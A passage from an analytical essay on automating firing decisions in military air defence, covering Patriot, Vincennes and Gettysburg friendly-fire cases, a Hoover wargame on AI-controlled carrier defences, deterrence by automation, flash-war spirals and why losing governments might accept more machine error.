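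The standby arrangement was supposed to put a human decision back into an automatic process, through a control that crews already used to prepare launchers. After the change, readying a launcher in automatic mode with a track on the screen gave the system permission to fire. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not stopped the engagement after launch. Hawley thought the reprimand unwarranted, and Central Command announced in 2004 that no disciplinary action was justified.

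### How a rare error became a common one

The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened areas Patriot was defending during the 30 days of major fighting. Patriot engaged all nine missiles and probably destroyed them. Hawley counts 11 engagements by US batteries, two of which hit friendly aircraft.

Measured against all those flights, the error rate was about one in 20,500. Measured against engagements, it was 18 percent. The share of engagements that are mistaken is:

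share mistaken = Nq / (Nq + Md)

M is the number of real missiles and d is the proportion of them that the weapon engages. With N at 41,000, q at 1/20,500, M at nine and d at one, the share of engagements that are mistaken is 2/11. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles through the same traffic and Patriot had engaged them all, the same software would have looked excellent, because the share would have been about 0.2 percent.

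Though two accidents are too few to give a reliable value for q, the calculation fits the board's main criticism of how the Army ran Patriot. The system's protocol was largely automatic, and operators were trained to trust the software. That approach would suit a heavy missile attack, but in this war there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every ballistic missile engagement. With about 60 batteries operating, the board estimated that there were millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft.

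The board also blamed the poor performance of Mode 4 IFF and weak links between air-defence systems, which could leave a battery "very much alone". It was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed the IFF, since many exercises had shown the problem.

Hawley's explanation begins with earlier operational tests, which showed that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. The findings did not reach operators' training or procedures. The Army assumed that crews would compensate for the software's faults and never tested whether they could. It also put inexperienced people in key positions and drilled them in routines. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged that after 12 years of training mainly on ballistic missiles, officers had lost some of the skills needed to follow everything else in the sky.

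He does not mainly blame the operators. They did what the Army had taught them and showed automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The general who asked Hawley's laboratory to investigate described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic."

Both the board and Hawley wanted soldiers to have more control over engagements. The Tornado shootdown suggests that requiring a soldier to press a button before firing would not be enough. The Patriot crew also needed a working radio, the right codes and some practice in questioning what the screen showed.

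### What changed afterwards

After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, barred them from firing without specific permission for each engagement, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for units to get permission, so the decision in effect "took Patriot out of the fight". No more missiles came, so the restriction did no harm. If Iraq had fired more, the two mistaken engagements might well have led to a Patriot unit failing to engage a real missile. According to Hawley, the Air Force still held engagement authority in 2017.

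The Army added oversight to the chain of decisions and taught trainees how to question the computer's classifications. Officers had concluded that two people in a van could no longer run engagements safely, so the Army also tested a new fire coordination centre at battalion level, modelled roughly on the combat information centre of an Aegis cruiser. During the 2006 test of that centre and new software, Hawley's team saw simulated friendly-fire incidents, and the conditions that produce them, far too often. More than ten years after the war, Hawley still thought training was too short and that soldiers left the job before they became highly skilled.

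The Army accepted that Patriot can be wrong, which Hawley considers the most important change, but it was less willing to pay for the expertise that would let a crew recognise the system's errors.

### The Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The Airbus climbed along a commercial air route with its transponder sending a civilian code, but a sailor on the Vincennes reported a military code and the crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. The military signal probably came from an aircraft on the ground, because the sailor had left his equipment set to the area around the airfield.

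Men in the operations room then reported that the aircraft was descending and speeding up as it approached. The ship's recordings show that it was climbing. The ship's crew warned the aircraft on the military and civilian distress frequencies and got no answer. Captain Will Rogers had just under four minutes between learning of a possible threat and deciding to shoot. He authorised two missiles, which killed all 290 people aboard.

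Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's inquiry, found that Aegis had worked as designed. The system did not fire the missiles automatically. The crew had expected an attack, and under stress they interpreted what they saw and heard to fit that expectation. Rogers could have overruled them, but he was also directing a gun battle.

The ship's large screens did not show an aircraft's altitude, so someone had to read it from a small display and compare successive readings to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. In *Machine Failing*, Ding (2024) uses the Vincennes as one of four cases to argue that flaws in how militaries buy and develop software contribute to accidents. That argument is compatible with Fogarty's finding that the system worked as designed, since the design itself may have been poor.

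In 2003, Patriot crews trusted a system that was wrong. In 1988, Aegis recorded the airliner's height correctly, but crew members reported that it was descending. Aegis would not necessarily have done better by itself. A rule that allowed fire only at descending aircraft would have spared the airliner, but the crew would have set that rule, and they had also labeled the airliner an F-14. An automatic mode working from that wrong identity might have fired sooner.

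Hawley found no mention of the Vincennes in the records of the Army programme meant to fit Patriot to its operators, although specialists in human error had discussed the case widely. The Army had fifteen years to learn from it before Patriot shot down the Tornado.

### After the Stark

The Stark lost 37 sailors fourteen months before the Vincennes fired. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review of the Vincennes inquiry that the loss had led to revised rules of engagement. The new rules stressed that captains did not have to be shot at before responding and had a clear duty to protect their ships and crews. The Stark's own rules had already allowed it to fire first in self-defense, so the change was partly one of emphasis, but captains in the Gulf in 1988 also knew that the Stark had waited and been hit.

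The memory of the Stark probably made American commanders readier to fire. It can't have been the whole explanation, because Captain David Carlson of the frigate Sides knew the same history, was tracking the same aircraft under the same rules, and judged that it was not a threat. Rogers also let the aircraft come closer than the 20 miles at which he had planned to engage. The gun battle and the false report that the aircraft was descending better explain why Rogers fired and Carlson did not.

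The Navy treated the captains of the Stark and the Vincennes differently. Glenn Brindel of the Stark left the Navy with a reprimand and a lower rank. Rogers stayed in command of the Vincennes until 1989. The Pentagon disciplined nobody for the shootdown, and Rogers later received the Legion of Merit, a senior decoration, for his service as the ship's captain. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims.

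An officer comparing the two careers might decide that a missed engagement was the more dangerous mistake, and so favour automatic mode whenever an attack seemed possible. But the two cases are not directly comparable. The Navy reprimanded Brindel for his ship's lack of readiness, not for a considered decision to hold fire, and Rogers's medal covered his whole period in command. Fogarty's inquiry also judged Rogers by what his crew had told him, which indicated that the aircraft was attacking.

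The Navy has not always been lenient about mistaken shots. It relieved the captain of the Gettysburg about a month after his ship shot down an American jet, even though nobody died.

### The Gettysburg

The Gettysburg, a cruiser of the same class as the Vincennes, was running air defence for the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. In the early hours of 22 December 2024 it fired two missiles at Navy F/A-18s returning to the carrier. The two men in the first jet watched the missile turn towards them and ejected just before it exploded. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind its target. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), drawing on the Navy's investigation, recounts that the crew had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

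Houthi forces had been firing drones and cruise missiles at the carrier's group that night, earlier than the Americans expected. The Gettysburg's crew thought all friendly aircraft had landed. They had labelled the two jets "unknown" and then took them for anti-ship missiles. The ship had had trouble with its IFF and with Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions. Link 16 had been down for about three hours that evening. The sailors on watch did not know that the IFF was failing, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. A landing helicopter had also forced the crew to reduce radar coverage until shortly before the ship fired.

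The machines therefore contributed to the mistake, but a person decided to fire. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that investigators called the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" given all the information available to him, and also found that the crew had relied too heavily on the ship's technology. The Navy's summary, in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the mistake to a lack of joint training, poor cohesion and the failure of others on the cruiser to challenge the decision forcefully. The Gettysburg had operated with the carrier group for only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown.

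People also had chances to stop it. Someone radioed, "Stop shooting at us." The officer supervising the group's watch took almost five minutes after the first report to order a ceasefire. The investigation also found that the admiral in charge should have prevented the second shot, according to Task & Purpose.

The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, and officials acknowledged that the IFF problem also affected other ships. Those repairs should lower q whether a person or a machine decides. If the Gettysburg had been in an automatic mode with the same faulty picture, the outcome could easily have been the same, or worse for the third jet.

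### Kuwait and the Strait of Hormuz

On 2 March 2026, during the US-Israeli war on Iran, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait while Iran was attacking with aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributes the losses to a mistake by "Kuwaiti air defenses". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites people familiar with the matter who said that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was responsible. If so, a pilot fired, rather than the ground-based and perhaps automated missile battery that CENTCOM's wording suggests.

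*Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reports that later Congressional Research Service data also list the three jets as lost to friendly fire. Neither those data nor Central Command's statement attributes the mistake to automation, so the incident is a poor argument against automatic air defence unless an investigation shows that automation caused it.

A more recent case also seems to have involved a crewed aircraft. On 4 December 2026, an American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz after what Central Command called "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*, reports that it is unclear whether anything hit the jet and that the investigation continues.

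The 2003 F/A-18 shootdown is the only one of these with good evidence that an automatic mode released the missile. This does not show that people are more dangerous than machines, because people take most of the shots at aircraft, and nobody has published how many correct decisions either has made in comparable conditions.

### How militaries lower the cost of error

A military that wants to delegate more can reduce any of the three terms in the formula. Closing the airspace reduces N, as Ukraine did when it stopped civilian flights. Iran left its airspace open on 8 January 2020, hours after launching missiles at American forces in Iraq, and its air defences shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran, killing 176 people. Iranian investigators found that a missile operator had misjudged the aircraft's direction because his unit had not realigned its equipment after moving.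 He could not reach his commanders and fired without permission. MDAA's *One Year Ago* (2021), from an American group that advocates missile defence, insists that the loss of the Tornado was categorically different. The law and the circumstances did differ, but both crews were out of proper contact with headquarters and had misleading information about where a threat was coming from. Closing the airspace would have protected the passengers even if the operator had made the same mistakes.

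Militaries can't close the sky to their own aircraft, so they try to keep them clear of their own weapons. Planners in Iraq set up "airborne highways", and aircraft returning to base had to follow set speeds and heights. The Tornado's crew did so, but the people who wrote the procedures had not taken account of where the Patriot batteries were or where their missiles could reach. The Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors. Militaries can also restrict the weapon by giving it a firing sector, which limits the directions in which it may shoot. A ship can keep its gun from firing into the arc where its helicopter approaches, but the gun then can't fire at an attacker coming from that direction either.

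Transponders reduce q because a valid reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is only weak evidence that it is hostile. Suppose that one transponder in a hundred fails. Among the 41,000 flights over Iraq, that would leave 410 friendly aircraft silent, compared with nine missiles. A track chosen only for its silence would be friendly about 98 percent of the time. The system must therefore also use flight profile to tell them apart, which is why Patriot's broad criteria were so dangerous. After the Tornado was shot down, the head of the RAF's Strike Command recommended that every aircraft complete an IFF check with a controller after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warn its crew of every kind of transponder failure.

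Tighter firing criteria also reduce q, but they lead to more missed engagements if the enemy has a weapon the programmers did not expect. Batteries could safely have ignored anti-radiation missiles of types Iraq did not own, but only if intelligence about Iraq's arsenal was right. The Israeli navy was wrongly confident about Hezbollah's arsenal when a missile hit the Hanit.

When a weapon searches for its own targets, a person can draw an area on a map and restrict its attacks to that area. If harmless vehicles are spread evenly across the countryside, N rises in proportion to the area, so shrinking a square from ten kilometres on each side to two cuts N by a factor of 25. The limit on how long the weapon may search also matters, because a road that was empty at launch may have a bus on it half an hour later. Pentagon leaders had both problems in mind when they declined to field LOCAAS. Whoever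 draws the area makes part of the judgement that an operator would otherwise make at the moment of firing, with more time to think but older information.

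## When a mistaken shot could start a war

When Patriot batteries shot down two allied jets in 2003, the war had already begun. A warship in a crisis short of war faces a further danger. Hostile aircraft and boats may be close enough to attack within seconds, yet the ship's own first shot could begin the war that both governments hope to avoid. The cost of one mistaken engagement, C, then has two parts:

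C = D + w × W

D is the direct harm, w is the chance that the mistake leads to war, and W is the harm the war would do. Suppose a ship wrongly fires on a fishing boat and kills 20 people, and the mistake has a one-in-a-thousand chance of starting a war that kills 100,000. The expected harm from war is another 100 deaths, five times the direct harm.

Failing to fire at a real attacker can also lead to war. An enemy that sinks an aircraft carrier with 5,000 people aboard has probably started one, so the danger of war does not by itself favour keeping a person in the loop. Other features of a crisis do favour it. An attack is less likely on any given day than in wartime, and more harmless objects are within reach because airliners still fly and fishing boats still work. The rival's forces also come close on purpose to intimidate. In the US Navy's training story, a pilot who fixes his radar on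 a ship is about to launch a missile, but in a standoff he may only be making a threat, and a radar receiver cannot distinguish the two.

### A carrier group near Taiwan

Researchers at Stanford University and its Hoover Institution built a wargame around this problem. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes how 214 people with military, intelligence, government or academic backgrounds played it in 48 teams.

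Each team plays the deputies on the US National Security Council, who advise the President. In the scenario, set in 2026, the United States has promised Taiwan a large package of missiles, China has held exercises that look like a rehearsal for invasion, and an American carrier group is near the Taiwan Strait. Chinese fighters fly over the American ships and lock their missile systems on to them. Small boats of China's maritime militia, whose crews include fishermen, come close enough to risk collisions. When a destroyer with a mechanical fault tries to return to port, the boats crowd it, and militiamen fire light weapons at a helicopter bringing extra guards. Nobody is hurt, and the American commander does not return fire.

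The briefing gives the players several reasons to delegate. The crews are overworked, and human-operated defences cannot respond fast enough to the growing number of threats. A new AI system can link all the group's defensive weapons, tell friend from foe and decide which targets to fire on first. It can work with a human in the loop or autonomously, and full autonomy makes the group 25 to 30 percent more effective in combat because the system fires faster. The system has passed its tests, but nobody has used it in a crisis. The group's commander wants to switch it on, which requires the President's permission. The President's priorities, in order, are to protect the lives of American service members, minimise damage to the ships and avoid escalating the crisis.

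In the first move, teams choose one or more of seven orders. These range from holding fire whatever happens to letting commanders fire on nearby Chinese vessels with any weapon they think appropriate. Three of the orders specify who controls the defences: the AI picks the target and fires, the AI picks the target and a person fires, or a person does both.

The researchers randomly varied two facts they gave the teams. They told some teams that the system had assessed threats correctly in 70 to 85 percent of tests, and others 95 to 99 percent. They also told some teams that crews had only basic training on the system, and others that crews had trained thoroughly in conditions much like the crisis. Neither fact had a detectable effect on what the human teams chose.

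In the second move, the President has switched the system on, whatever the team advised. After three days and hundreds of incidents, a destroyer connected to the system fires on militia boats and causes heavy Chinese casualties. For some teams, China then declares the seas around Taiwan its internal waters and moves to control the island's airspace. For others, China denounces the shooting but calls for calm and withdraws its boats from around the carrier group. This difference did affect the teams' choices.

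Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs the Hoover Institution's wargaming programme, described preliminary findings in an interview with the institution after about 300 people had played. She said players generally did not trust the AI and hedged when they adopted it. Nobody wanted a person to work without any help from a machine, but players preferred some human oversight even if it made the system less effective.

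The journalist Joshua Keating (2026) joined a session in Washington in autumn 2025 and described it for Vox in *How AI could make wars go nuclear*. His group of political staffers and China specialists played China's military leaders, who had a similar system that was 95 percent accurate in tests. Every group in the session kept a human in the loop, however dangerous the crisis became, but the script still had the system malfunction and kill Americans.

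### Why better accuracy did not persuade the players

It is odd that teams trusted a system that was wrong 1% of the time no more than one that was wrong 30% of the time. This may be partly because the experiment was small. If the teams were divided evenly, 24 heard the high accuracy figure and 24 the low one. With groups that small, the researchers could reliably detect only a difference of about 35 percentage points in how often teams chose an order, so they could easily have missed a modest effect of accuracy.

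The players may also have had good reason to treat both versions alike. Suppose the system makes one judgement in each of 300 incidents and its errors are independent. It would make about 90 errors at 70 percent accuracy, 15 at 95 percent and three at 99 percent. Even at 99 percent, it would have only about a 5 percent chance of making no errors. Some errors would be failures to fire, but a team that thought a single mistaken shot could start a war could sensibly refuse full autonomy at any of these accuracy levels.

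Schneider's explanation is a lack of trust. But if players had only doubted the system's accuracy, a better test score should have reassured them, unless they did not believe the score. Some may have cared more about keeping the power to change course than about how often the machine was right. The President ranked protecting the crews and ships above avoiding escalation, and players were briefed that autonomy would make the group fight better. Players who still wanted human approval either doubted that claim or gave escalation more weight than the President had.

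The game cannot show how asset vulnerability affects the choice, because every team defended the same carrier group against the same threat. Testing that would require some teams to defend, say, an uncrewed supply ship, or to face missiles already in the air. Lamparth and colleagues came a little closer with a parallel experiment that used three OpenAI language models to simulate teams of players, in some games without the President's priorities. With the priorities, GPT-3.5 chose fully automatic fire in about 14 more games per hundred and full human control in about 16 fewer. GPT-4 was less likely to hold fire but no more likely to let the machine shoot. These models are long out of date, and the priorities covered avoiding escalation as well as protecting crews, so the result is at most a hint that stressing crew safety can encourage delegation. The same comparison is impossible for the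 human teams, because they all received the priorities.

Nobody in the game was in danger either. Keating's fellow players deliberated over coffee and bagels and were setting policy for a week. A captain who believes a missile is coming may choose differently than they did.

The game also offers a cruder choice than a real captain has, because its orders put all the automated defences under one setting. A boat moving at 30 knots takes two minutes to cover a nautical mile, so a person has time to approve a shot. A missile at the same distance leaves only seconds. A captain could require human approval to fire at boats and let the last-line guns fire automatically at anything flying as fast as a missile. Teams that rejected automatic fire against fishermen might have accepted it against missiles.

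Finally, the players were mostly American, and nationality may matter. Schneider has found that Americans of all kinds tend to open a game by gathering intelligence and playing for time, while some of her foreign players are more aggressive in their first move. In another of her games, South American officers were more willing than NATO players to attack nuclear forces early. In Keating's session, Americans played Chinese roles, which is useful practice for them but poor evidence of what Chinese officers would do.

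### Giving up control to make a threat believable

In his 2019 paper *When Speed Kills*, Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania and former Pentagon official, gives one reason why leaders might want to delegate firing decisions to machines in a crisis and one reason why they usually will not. According to *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, a summary of his talk on the subject by the research institute GovAI, he focuses on two features of autonomous weapons: they may act faster, and they may leave people with less control over battlefield decisions.

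The case for delegation treats the loss of control as an advantage. It runs as follows:

1. A threat deters only if the other side believes that someone will carry it out.
2. A leader facing a nuclear-armed rival has strong reasons to back down at the last moment, so the rival may not believe the threat.
3. A weapon that fires automatically at anything crossing a line gives the leader no last moment in which to back down.
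4. A rival who knows this will believe the threat and stay behind the line.

Cold War strategists compared this kind of commitment to a game of chicken in which one driver throws the steering wheel out of the window. Horowitz applies the comparison to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the US Navy blockaded Cuba to stop Soviet weapons from arriving. He imagines that President Kennedy could have programmed the Navy's weapons to fire on any Soviet ship that tried to get through.

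There is some evidence that automation makes a threat more believable. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes a survey experiment with British members of parliament and the British public. In the imagined scenario, Russia invades Estonia and threatens NATO countries with nuclear attack if they help Estonia. Both groups found the threat more credible, and were more willing to back down, when Russia had automated it.

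Those respondents learned about the automation from the survey, but a real rival would have to discover it and believe it. A driver can see the other driver throw a steering wheel out of the window, but a Soviet captain could not have seen which mode an American ship's weapons were in. Kennedy could also have changed the setting back without telling anyone. A government could demonstrate the weapon or let inspectors examine it, but that would reveal how it works and perhaps how to defeat it.

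The rival must also be able to stay behind the line, and the machine must recognise correctly who has crossed it. Engines fail, storms push ships off course and orders arrive late. During the Cuban crisis, the captain of the Soviet submarine B-59 could not contact Moscow while American ships were dropping depth charges around him, and he nearly fired a nuclear torpedo. A person on either side could still consider what a nuclear war would mean for his own family when interpreting such an incident, whereas a programmed weapon would respond only as its designers had planned.

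Horowitz argues that in a crisis, militaries value little more than knowing what is happening and keeping control of decisions. Letting a machine decide to fire gives up some of that control when it matters most, so he thinks leaders will usually refuse, even if the threat of automatic fire might deter an enemy.

Kennedy's actual conduct fits this better than the thought experiment does. The U.S. Naval Institute's *25 years after blink* (1987) recounts that the President made every boarding decision himself and that Washington kept authority until the last possible moment. The White House chose to board non-Soviet ships first, which signalled its intentions without an immediate clash with Moscow. A weapon programmed to fire on every Soviet ship that crossed a line would have removed that option. But Kennedy's close control of the boardings did not prevent the near miss with the submarine.

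The two parts of Horowitz's argument are compatible, because leaders' strong dislike of giving up control explains both why they will seldom do it and why it impresses a rival when they do. The Hoover players behaved much as he predicts, although they were advising a President rather than risking their own authority.

Horowitz gives the exceptions more weight in a later work, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), where he argues that states will take more risks with automation if they doubt that their nuclear forces could survive a first strike. He also expects trust in a new technology to change with experience. Users often trust it too much at first, then too little after it disappoints them, before their expectations match its performance. The Hoover players might have had too little trust, though a good deal of reluctance is justified if a system can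 be expected to make 15 errors in 300 incidents.

### Flash war

Leaders who mean to keep control may still lose it if weapons on both sides react to one another faster than people can intervene. In *Army of None*, Paul Scharre, another former Pentagon official, calls this danger a "flash war". He compares it to the flash crash of 2010, when trading programs reacting to one another helped drive the Dow Jones share index down by nearly 9 percent within minutes. Prices recovered in less than an hour. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) points out that a war might be harder to reverse, because a spiral of attack and counter-attack could do catastrophic harm before anyone stepped in. There is also no one who can stop two hostile navies at once, as a stock exchange can halt trading for everyone.

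In a simple model, such a spiral grows only if each shot causes the other side's weapons to fire more than one shot in return, on average. Call that average r. One mistaken shot draws r replies, those draw r², and so on. If r is one half, the exchange totals about two shots and dies out. If r is two and each reply takes ten seconds, the weapons fire 64 shots in the volley one minute after the mistake. Real forces would run out of ammunition or targets, but by then the two countries might well be at war.

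The value of r depends heavily on what the weapons are allowed to shoot at. When Phalanx destroys an incoming missile, it harms nobody on the other side and gives the enemy's weapons no attack to respond to. Automatic modes that fire only at missiles therefore add little to the risk of a spiral, as long as they identify the missiles correctly. The risk is greater if weapons automatically fire at crewed boats, as in the Hoover game, or at the ship or launcher that a missile came from.

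Either side can stop the exchange by requiring a person to approve its return fire, but it must then take the other's fire while that person decides. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (2018) warns that people in or on the loop could become liabilities because of their reaction time. Each navy might prefer that both wait for human approval but fear being the only one to do so.

*Risky Business*, from NTI, an American organisation working on nuclear risks, summarises remarks in which Horowitz saw a potentially large risk to crisis stability from autonomy in conventional weapons. A country that fights at machine speed may win or lose sooner. In his 2026 article, he adds that a state which fears losing that fast may authorise others in advance to fire. But faster computers can also give leaders more time, if the computers detect a launch sooner and people use the extra minutes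 to think.

Others doubt that leaders would let matters go so far. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* criticizes predictions of flash wars as untested and reports an attempt to test them. In early 2023, its researchers ran two crisis games with 29 players, all with at least ten years of national security experience. The players led a nuclear power whose ally was in a dispute with a rival nuclear power. One group knew how far the rival had adopted AI and the other did not. This difference had no statistically significant effect on their first responses, and more than 60 percent of players in each group combined several kinds of pressure, such as diplomacy and military moves. In its discussions, the group that did not know made more use of diplomacy to reduce the uncertainty. CSIS argues that no senior leader is likely to hand every decision in a crisis to an algorithm.

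This is a weak test of flash war because the organisers had scripted the rival's moves, so two automated systems never had a chance to react to each other. A flash war also does not require a leader to hand over every decision. Many captains could each hand over one kind of decision, for good local reasons, and together create the conditions for a spiral.

CSIS also argues that wars are so rare that an algorithm trained on past events would seldom predict that one was about to start. That may be true of software that forecasts wars, but an air-defence system only checks whether a track meets its criteria. Patriot mistook the Tornado for a missile even though the war involved very few missiles. The players worried that a highly automated rival might misread extra reconnaissance flights as escalation.

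An automated choice can raise the danger even when the weapon hits what its commander intended. Stephen Herzog, a nonproliferation scholar whom Keating interviewed, imagines the United States trying to destroy a Chinese target with a long-range missile carrying a conventional warhead. The launch fails, and an AI battle-management system reassigns the strike to a submarine just off the Chinese coast. The substitution is efficient, but it could leave Chinese leaders with seconds instead of minutes to decide whether the attack is nuclear. In the cost formula, w has risen even though no mistaken engagement has occurred.

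### Automated self-defence

Armed forces commonly let commanders defend their units without asking the government first, and an automatic mode lets a machine do the same. Erskine and Miller (2026) argue in *Computer says, "war"?* that automated self-defence could in effect delegate the start of a war. Two autonomous submarines or aircraft might react to each other until their encounter became a battle, or a program might respond to a cyber attack by launching another. Political leaders would have approved the weapons and the rules, perhaps years earlier, but none of them would have decided to fight that war.

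A rule that is sensible for one destroyer, such as firing on any boat that comes within a set distance, may lead to war if the boat belongs to a nuclear power. The Hoover scenario requires the President's permission, presumably because the captain who sets the distance is thinking about collisions and bombs, while the President may be thinking about Taiwan. But the President has to give that permission days before the incident, with little idea of which boat it will involve.

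Erskine and Miller distinguish automated self-defence from decision-support systems, which offer predictions or recommendations but leave the final decision to people. They worry that leaders will defer to such systems because fluent language models seem to reason and exercise judgement. They think existing AI will inevitably contribute more directly to decisions about going to war. The Hoover players' reluctance is some evidence against this prediction in cases where the machine would do the firing, but we can infer little from it about how far officials would rely on a machine's report.

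A recent case suggests that militaries may rely on AI too readily. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care* (Biddle, 2026) relays a CNN report about an analyst at US Special Operations Command who used a language model to produce an intelligence report in spring 2026. The report wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. Biddle's title overstates this evidence, since boarding the ship might have led only to an angry protest. But the false report still brought American forces close to a confrontation with a nuclear power, even though people controlled every weapon involved. Requiring someone to approve each shot would have helped little if that person had read the same report.

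Past mistakes suggest that w is usually small. The United States did not attack Iraq over the Stark, and it avoided a full-scale war with Iran after the Vincennes shot down the airliner. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, which caused a diplomatic crisis but no fighting. Three cases are too few to give a reliable probability, and Keating notes that in 1999 China's military was much smaller and its relations with Washington were friendlier. In each case the attack also ended quickly, and the governments had days to explain, apologise or decide that revenge was not worth it, a delay that automated replies would remove.

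The second move of the Hoover game gives some idea of how officials might use such a pause. After the misfire, about 65 percent of the teams that had at first been restrained took an aggressive line, compared with 94 percent of those that had begun aggressively. Lamparth and colleagues define "aggressive" broadly, to include gathering foreign intelligence and raising arms production as well as military attack. The teams also responded to what China did next. A captain deciding whether to switch on an automatic mode therefore has to guess how a foreign government would react to a mistake.

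After the Cuban crisis, Washington and Moscow set up a hotline so their leaders could talk directly. Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the Cold War agreement about incidents at sea, under which states would share information about the autonomous systems they deploy. If two navies knew roughly what would make each other's weapons fire, their captains could avoid setting them off. The agreement would also help a government persuade a rival that a shot had been a malfunction, provided the rival's own weapons had not already fired back.

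## Desperation in a losing conflict

A government that is already losing a war may feel it has much less to lose from a mistaken shot than a government trying to stay out of one, because it expects a disaster anyway. A leader or commander is desperate when they expect to lose on the present course and think the loss would be so bad that few other outcomes look worse. Because desperation depends on how people believe the conflict will end, a side may be desperate while its front line still holds, or sure of winning while one of its battalions takes terrible losses.

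Losing armies often have jammed radio links, too few soldiers, and reason to fear that the enemy will destroy their means of striking back. Any of these problems can lead a military to automate the decision to fire, but winning armies can have them too. One way to distinguish them from desperation is to ask what would make automation unnecessary. If the problem is jamming, a drone that trails a fibre-optic cable solves it. An army short of pilots needs recruits, and a government afraid for its missiles needs stronger silos or more submarines. A desperate commander might have all of these remedies and still let the machine decide, because it fires faster and its mistakes seem minor compared with losing.

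Desperation should therefore have more effect on how much error an army will accept than on how much automation it buys. The clearest sign of this would be a commander switching on a weapon that the army had judged too unreliable a year earlier.

### Why a losing leader might gamble

One explanation for why leaders escalate wars they are losing is what political scientists call "gambling for resurrection". Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, argue that because citizens know much less than their leader about a foreign war, they can't easily tell a bad decision from bad luck. They therefore tend to judge by results and remove leaders who lose. That threat discourages reckless wars, but it also gives a leader whose war is going badly a reason to escalate. Peace on poor terms would end the leader's career, while escalation will probably fail but offers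 some chance of staying in office, and the country bears most of the losses.

Suppose that holding out is worth 100 to a country and defeat is worth nothing. Its commanders could let a machine decide when to fire. This would improve the odds of holding out, but the machine might make a catastrophic error that causes a loss of 150, such as shooting down a neutral country's airliner and bringing that country into the war.

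| | Without delegation | With delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of holding out | 10% | 30% |
| Chance of a catastrophic error | 0% | 20% |
| Expected value for the country | 10 | 0 |
| Chance that the leader stays in power | 10% | 30% |

The country's expected value with delegation is 0.3 × 100 − 0.2 × 150 = 0, so its citizens should refuse. But a leader who would lose power after any defeat, and who cares only about keeping it, triples the chance of doing so by delegating. Even if the error would also bring the leader down, and is equally likely whether or not the country holds out, delegation gives the leader a 24 percent chance of staying in power, compared with 10 percent without it.

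If the chance of error were below about 13 percent, the country would also gain from delegating firing decisions to machines. A losing government that does so may therefore be acting in its citizens' interests, but an outsider would need to know the error rate to know whether it is.

Germany took a similar gamble in 1917, though people did the firing. Its leaders feared they would lose a long war, and from February they let submarine captains sink merchant ships without warning, including neutral ones. They knew this might bring the United States into the war but hoped to starve Britain into peace first. Britain held out, and the United States declared war in April.

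Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave a psychological reason for such gambles that doesn't require a selfish leader. In *Prospect Theory* (1979), they asked 95 people to choose between a certain gain of 3,000 Israeli pounds and an 80 percent chance of gaining 4,000. Eighty percent took the certain gain. When the same sums were losses, 92 percent preferred an 80 percent chance of losing 4,000 to a certain loss of 3,000, even though the gamble lost 3,200 on average. People took risks to avoid a sure loss, partly because each further loss hurt less than the one before.

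This effect may be too weak to change the decision in the invented example. Suppose the leader shares the country's interests, measures every outcome against holding out, and expects the error only when the country also loses. Defeat is then a loss of 100, and defeat plus the error is a loss of 250. Delegating replaces a 90 percent chance of losing 100 with a 50 percent chance of losing 100 and a 20 percent chance of losing 250. Leaving aside how people distort probabilities, the leader will delegate only if losing 250 feels less than twice as bad as losing 100. The curve that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992 makes it feel about 2.2 times as bad, so a typical person would narrowly refuse. The leader who stands to lose office has a much stronger motive to delegate.

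Kahneman and Tversky also found that people who usually gamble to avoid a certain loss do the opposite when the larger loss is very unlikely. In their 1979 paper, 83 percent chose a certain loss of 5 over a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 5,000. A commander may likewise give too much weight to a tiny chance of a catastrophic machine error, even in a losing war. All these choices involved imaginary money, so they are only a rough guide to how leaders behave when their country or their own life is at stake.

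### Attack drones in Ukraine

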